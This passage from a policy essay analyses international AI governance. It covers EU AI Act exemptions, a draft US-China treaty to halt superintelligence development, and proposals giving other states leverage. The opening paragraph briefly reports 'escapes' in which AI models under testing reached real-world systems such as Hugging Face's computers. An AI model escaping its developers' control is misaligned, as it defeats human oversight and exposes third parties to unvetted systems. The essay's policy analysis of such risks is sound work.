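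The law may not cover the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies, because both companies were testing their models at the time. The Commission could answer in two ways. First, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's computers were real-world systems, though OpenAI hadn't meant to test anything there. Second, the Act requires companies with the most powerful models to assess serious risks from developing them as well as from selling them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes might count as a failure to do so.

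If the lawyers are right, a company could do its most dangerous work before release without having to explain it to the EU. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes. The EU can use access to its market to influence what companies sell there, but it has much less influence over a model that a government keeps for itself.

The EU faces political limits too. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Europe also depends on American models, so removing one from the market would hurt European businesses as well as the developer.

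### Why a small market can't copy this

Suppose a hypothetical American company sells $60 billion of AI services a year, including $12 billion in the EU and $30 million in Kenya. A fine of 3 percent of its worldwide sales would be $1.8 billion. The company would probably pay that to stay in Europe, but it would sooner leave Kenya. If Kenya instead fined it 3 percent of its Kenyan sales, the fine would be $900,000, and the company could pay it every year without changing anything. Kenya would also have to hire specialists to evaluate the models, which might cost more than the fines brought in.

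A single country can sometimes succeed, as Italy did. In March 2023 its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after explaining more clearly how it used people's data and giving them a way to object. But Italy was enforcing a privacy law shared with the rest of the EU, so OpenAI had to worry about other regulators doing the same.

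The same regulator had less success with DeepSeek in January 2025. The Chinese company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Italy ordered the service blocked, but anyone could still download DeepSeek's model weights elsewhere and run them. Market access is therefore a weaker check on developers that give their models away, as many Chinese developers do.

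Kenya could gain some of Europe's leverage by adopting common rules with its neighbours, so that a company unwilling to follow them would lose the whole regional market. Relying on the EU's work would be cheaper. Kenya could allow its hospitals to buy only models that meet European requirements, and ask the Commission to share what it learns. The Commission must protect companies' trade secrets, but it could tell Kenya which risks it had found and whether the developer had dealt with them.

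## A two-power AI agreement tested against each view

The fullest draft of a treaty led by two AI powers comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. They concede that neither government is worried enough to agree to this yet, but their fifteen articles are specific enough to show what everyone else would get. The main rules are:

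- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.
- Nobody may use more than 10²² operations without written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Owners must keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored building.
- Governments must restrict research that would make training or AI chips much more efficient.
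- An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, runs the treaty by consensus. Either member can veto decisions by the treaty's technical body.

The limits apply to the United States and China as much as to Kenya, so the draft is formally fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it reserves control for the two powers. If a Brazilian university wanted to train a model on 16 H100s for two weeks, which would exceed 10²² operations, an American and a Chinese inspector would examine its code and data, and either could refuse permission. Chinese inspectors could do the same in California, but Brazil would have no inspectors at any training run.

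The equality is also fragile. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect for every party once the Council agrees to it. The United States and China could therefore let themselves train larger models while keeping the limit for everyone else. A country that objected could leave with twelve months' notice, but only after giving up its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment.

### Why only two countries would decide

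Scher and colleagues give several reasons for such a small Council. The United States and China do most frontier development, so no agreement can work without them, and neither will join unless it can check the other to its own satisfaction. A small Council can also change the rules quickly.

How quickly governments can agree on a lower limit matters because developers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If agreement took a year, a developer could by then do with 10²⁴ operations what had taken 3 × 10²⁴ a year earlier. The ban on research should slow this trend but probably not stop it.

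However, the draft already has a faster procedure for emergencies. The head of the technical body can change the limits alone for thirty days, after which the Council must approve the change. A council of fifteen could also meet within thirty days. The better argument for a Council of two is that Washington and Beijing wouldn't accept a body that could outvote them.

The draft's commentary compares the Council to the board that oversees nuclear inspections. That board has 35 member states, most of them without nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues do expect the Council to grow, but they suggest adding states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", which would leave out countries with neither.

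### What everyone else would get

| Mechanism | Other parties | Non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Explanations of proposed amendments, and other information if the head of the technical body thinks it would reduce the risk of extinction | The same discretionary information, and a public statement about any attack under the treaty |
| Review conference | An invitation every three years, but no power to amend | Nothing |
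| Observer seats | A place in Council debates if the Council invites them, and a representative in the division that defines restricted research | Nothing |
| Independent inspection | A right to request an inspection, which the whole Council must approve | Nothing |
| Dispute settlement | A reply from the accused state within five days, then a decision by the Council | Nothing |
| Contestation | A right to propose amendments, which the Council must consider | Nothing |

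Suppose Kenya has joined and suspects that an American company is training a forbidden model in Texas. It could do the following:

1. Kenya notifies the United States, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days.
2. If the answer is unconvincing, Kenya asks for a challenge inspection.
3. The United States and China vote on the request, and the inspection goes ahead only if both agree.

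The United States can therefore block any inspection of itself, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a vote to stop one. Even if the United States agreed, the inspectors would report to the Council, not Kenya.

China would be Kenya's best hope. The technical body must pass everything it learns unfiltered to Washington and Beijing, and both run their own checks. China would probably notice a large forbidden run in Texas and object for its own reasons. But Kenya would get no help if both powers preferred to overlook a violation.

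The draft does give other parties some useful rights. No party may hide its activities from another's satellites, which would help Europe in particular. Parties must also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and the draft voids contracts that forbid employees to report violations.

Countries that don't join would be in a much worse position. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips, and would need the technical body's permission to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the chips in ordinary phones. Countries outside the agreement could still rent AI chips located in member countries, though Scher and colleagues note that members could end that access too.

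If there were credible evidence that a non-party was trying to build superintelligence, Article XII would let any party respond with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but the country attacked would have no right to be heard. A state free to stay out on these terms has only a little more choice than one that signs under threat.

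### How each view would amend the draft

| View | Articles it would change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Members answer only to one another | XII: allow force against non-parties only where the UN Charter does. VI: keep chip bans within members' existing trade promises. | Speed, since any permanent member of the Security Council could veto action against a secret project |
| Outsiders are owed information and reasons | XIII: publish a yearly compliance report with reasons. X: send inspectors' conclusions to all parties. XIV: answer serious proposals in writing. | Some secrecy, but little speed |
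| Outsiders are owed a hearing and a review | VI: give buyers notice, reasons and an appeal when parties refuse them chips. XI and XII: let independent judges rule on disputes and review attacks, including at a non-party's request. | Weeks of delay for each refusal, and less willingness in Washington and Beijing to join |
| Only shared power or equal limits will do | III and XIV: give other parties Council seats and a vote on amendments. IV: replace American and Chinese inspectors with international ones. | A large loss of willingness in Washington and Beijing, though other states might join more readily |

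Even people who think outsiders are owed no special procedures should object to Article XII. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that the speed of the threat may justify striking first. But Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model isn't one. The treaty's parties can promise not to treat such strikes on one another as aggression, but not on behalf of a country that never signed.

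Amendments that require the two powers to share information and give reasons would be the least burdensome, because most of the reports would come after decisions. Inspectors could tell all parties whether a site complied without describing its equipment.

Changing Article X to let a challenge inspection proceed unless both Council members voted to stop it would do more than a longer report. The Security Council made a similar change to its terrorism list in 2011. The draft already caps challenge inspections at twenty a year in each country, which should ease any fear in Washington that China and its friends would flood it with requests.

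People who demand equal limits could also ask for a vote only on amendments that would let Council members do what other parties may not. Article XIV could require a majority of all parties to approve such amendments, while the Council could still quickly tighten the limits for everyone. The two powers would lose only the option of exempting themselves, and if they refused, other governments would have good reason to suspect that they meant to use it.

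A training limit that applied equally to everyone wouldn't remove the advantages the United States and China already have. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above the limit, whose owners could keep using them. Nobody else could build an equivalent without an exemption, and no party would get access to another's models unless the owner agreed. American and Chinese companies might keep their lead for decades. The two powers could make up for this by promising every party access to the existing models on published terms, though that access might also help people misuse them.

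### What other proposals offer

Leaders outside the two powers have asked for a body with a much wider membership. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers of twenty countries, including Kenya, South Africa, Germany and Singapore. It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. It also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and to ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluations.

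*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries supporting the call the next day, September 22. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India hadn't signed. The call would at least give other states a place in talks during a crisis, which the draft treaty doesn't guarantee. But its supporters agreed only to "explore" the institution, and left open who would vote in it and whether it could inspect a country that objected.

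In November, some of the missing governments joined a more practical effort, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It lists nine governments, including Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format and to create a public repository. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down their models, even during training. The declaration contains no penalties, and Google and Meta aren't on the list, but outside governments did get promises from American companies without waiting for the US government to act.

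Anthropic's Dario Amodei made three proposals to the Security Council in September, according to Xinhua:

- Governments should make narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
- They should create systems that let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments.
- They should adopt common tests for dangerous models and notify one another of incidents that matter to global security.

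A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would bind everyone equally and need no privileged group. Unlike the draft treaty, it would also leave Anthropic free to build larger models. The main question for Kenya is which states would get to assess the models, and Xinhua's summary doesn't specify this.

An older design, proposed by Robert Trager and colleagues in 2023, would have judged all states by the same test. An international body would certify whole jurisdictions, much as the UN's aviation agency audits countries' air-safety systems, and members would refuse certain AI-related trade with countries that failed. In principle the United States could lose its certificate as easily as Kenya could, but few countries could afford to stop such trade with the United States.

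While these proposals mostly concern how a regime would start, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how it should end. He assumes that China and the NATO countries sign an agreement to limit computing power, and recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, which would need the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the limit for two years or let it lapse. A party could also withdraw with four months' notice, because builders have finished a frontier data centre in about that time.

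Finke's deadline would give smaller parties a say that they lack under the draft treaty, which has no end date. That say would resemble the vote that non-nuclear states had in 1995. But if the parties reached no agreement, the limit would disappear, which would most benefit the countries with the most chips. Canada or Portugal might accept bad terms to keep the limit. Kenya, which Finke's scenario leaves out, would have no vote.

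### Why the two powers might accept any duties

The United States and China can't halt AI development by themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the two without global enforcement would probably last only a couple of years before another developer caught up. The two powers therefore need help from other countries, which can ask for something in return.

Makers of chips and chip-making machines have the most to offer, above all TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. Two or three companies, including South Korea's SK Hynix, dominate the specialized memory that AI chips need. The treaty would put monitors in their factories and restrict research into better ways of making AI chips. ASML has about 44,000 employees and makes its money by improving its machines, so the Dutch government could reasonably demand a Council seat or an independent court in exchange for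 accepting these limits.

The Netherlands is also exposed to pressure, since ASML uses American parts and Washington has already pushed the Dutch to restrict its sales to China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan follow the treaty without formally joining, as it does with nuclear inspections. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but unless it negotiated special terms, it would have no vote and no right to request an inspection. These governments' leverage may also shrink as China builds its own chip industry, so they would do better to bargain before the treaty exists.

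Countries that host data centres can withhold sites, electricity and access for inspectors. This gives small states more bargaining power if the treaty sets a strict limit on computation than if it sets a loose one. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days. At 2025 prices those chips would cost roughly $31 million, which dozens of governments could afford. To enforce a limit of 10²⁴, Washington and Beijing would need help from police and customs officers in almost every country to look for clusters that small. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, the same chips would take about 32 years to reach it, and the two powers could ignore most countries.

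A large market such as the EU's is another asset, at least against companies that want to sell there.

Middle-sized powers could also threaten to build frontier AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford research group, argues that these "bridge powers" could pool their chips, data and researchers, as European countries pooled their efforts in Airbus, and that the resulting models would give them leverage in future negotiations. (Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, the lead author, is not the David Abecassis who helped draft the treaty.) Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but that together they can preserve some independence.

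Abecassis and colleagues make a fairly good case that the project is possible. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The EU also plans five sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. But many of those researchers would have to leave American companies, and the project would probably need American-designed chips. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. They project that a leading training run in 2028 will cost $6.6 billion, and the computers for it $20.6 billion.

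More seriously, if the bridge powers carried out the threat, they would add another frontier developer to a world that the treaty is meant to make safer. Once the treaty was in force, their project would be illegal for parties and might expose non-parties to attack. They can use the threat to improve the terms before signing, but they would have to be willing to build the models if the two powers refused to change those terms.

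Finke thinks reputation would be the great powers' main reason to keep their promises, especially if they still gained from trade with countries that lack advanced AI. He considers that uncertain. If AI let the United States and China make most of what they now import, other countries' goodwill and markets would matter less to them.

### States with nothing to trade

Many excluded states have none of these advantages. Chad, Haiti and Tuvalu have no advanced chip factories, few AI chips, small markets and no realistic chance of joining a rival frontier project. Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration, but it couldn't do much to Washington or Beijing if they ignored it. A few poor countries, such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, have minerals that electronics makers need, but a mine is far easier to replace than ASML.

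Weaker excluded states would depend on stronger ones to bargain for them, but India's history with supplier groups suggests that the strongest may accept a special deal and stop objecting. The two powers could offer the Netherlands a seat and Japan early access to the inspectors' reports while offering Chad nothing.

A clause borrowed from trade law might help. World Trade Organization members must generally extend any trade advantage they give one member to all the others. If one outside government won a right to information, a hearing or an appeal under an AI treaty, the treaty could extend that right to every state it affects. The Netherlands would lose little by insisting on this, since its own right to an explanation would be just as useful if Chad had one too. It would have to insist before getting its own seat, because it would have less reason to care once it had one.
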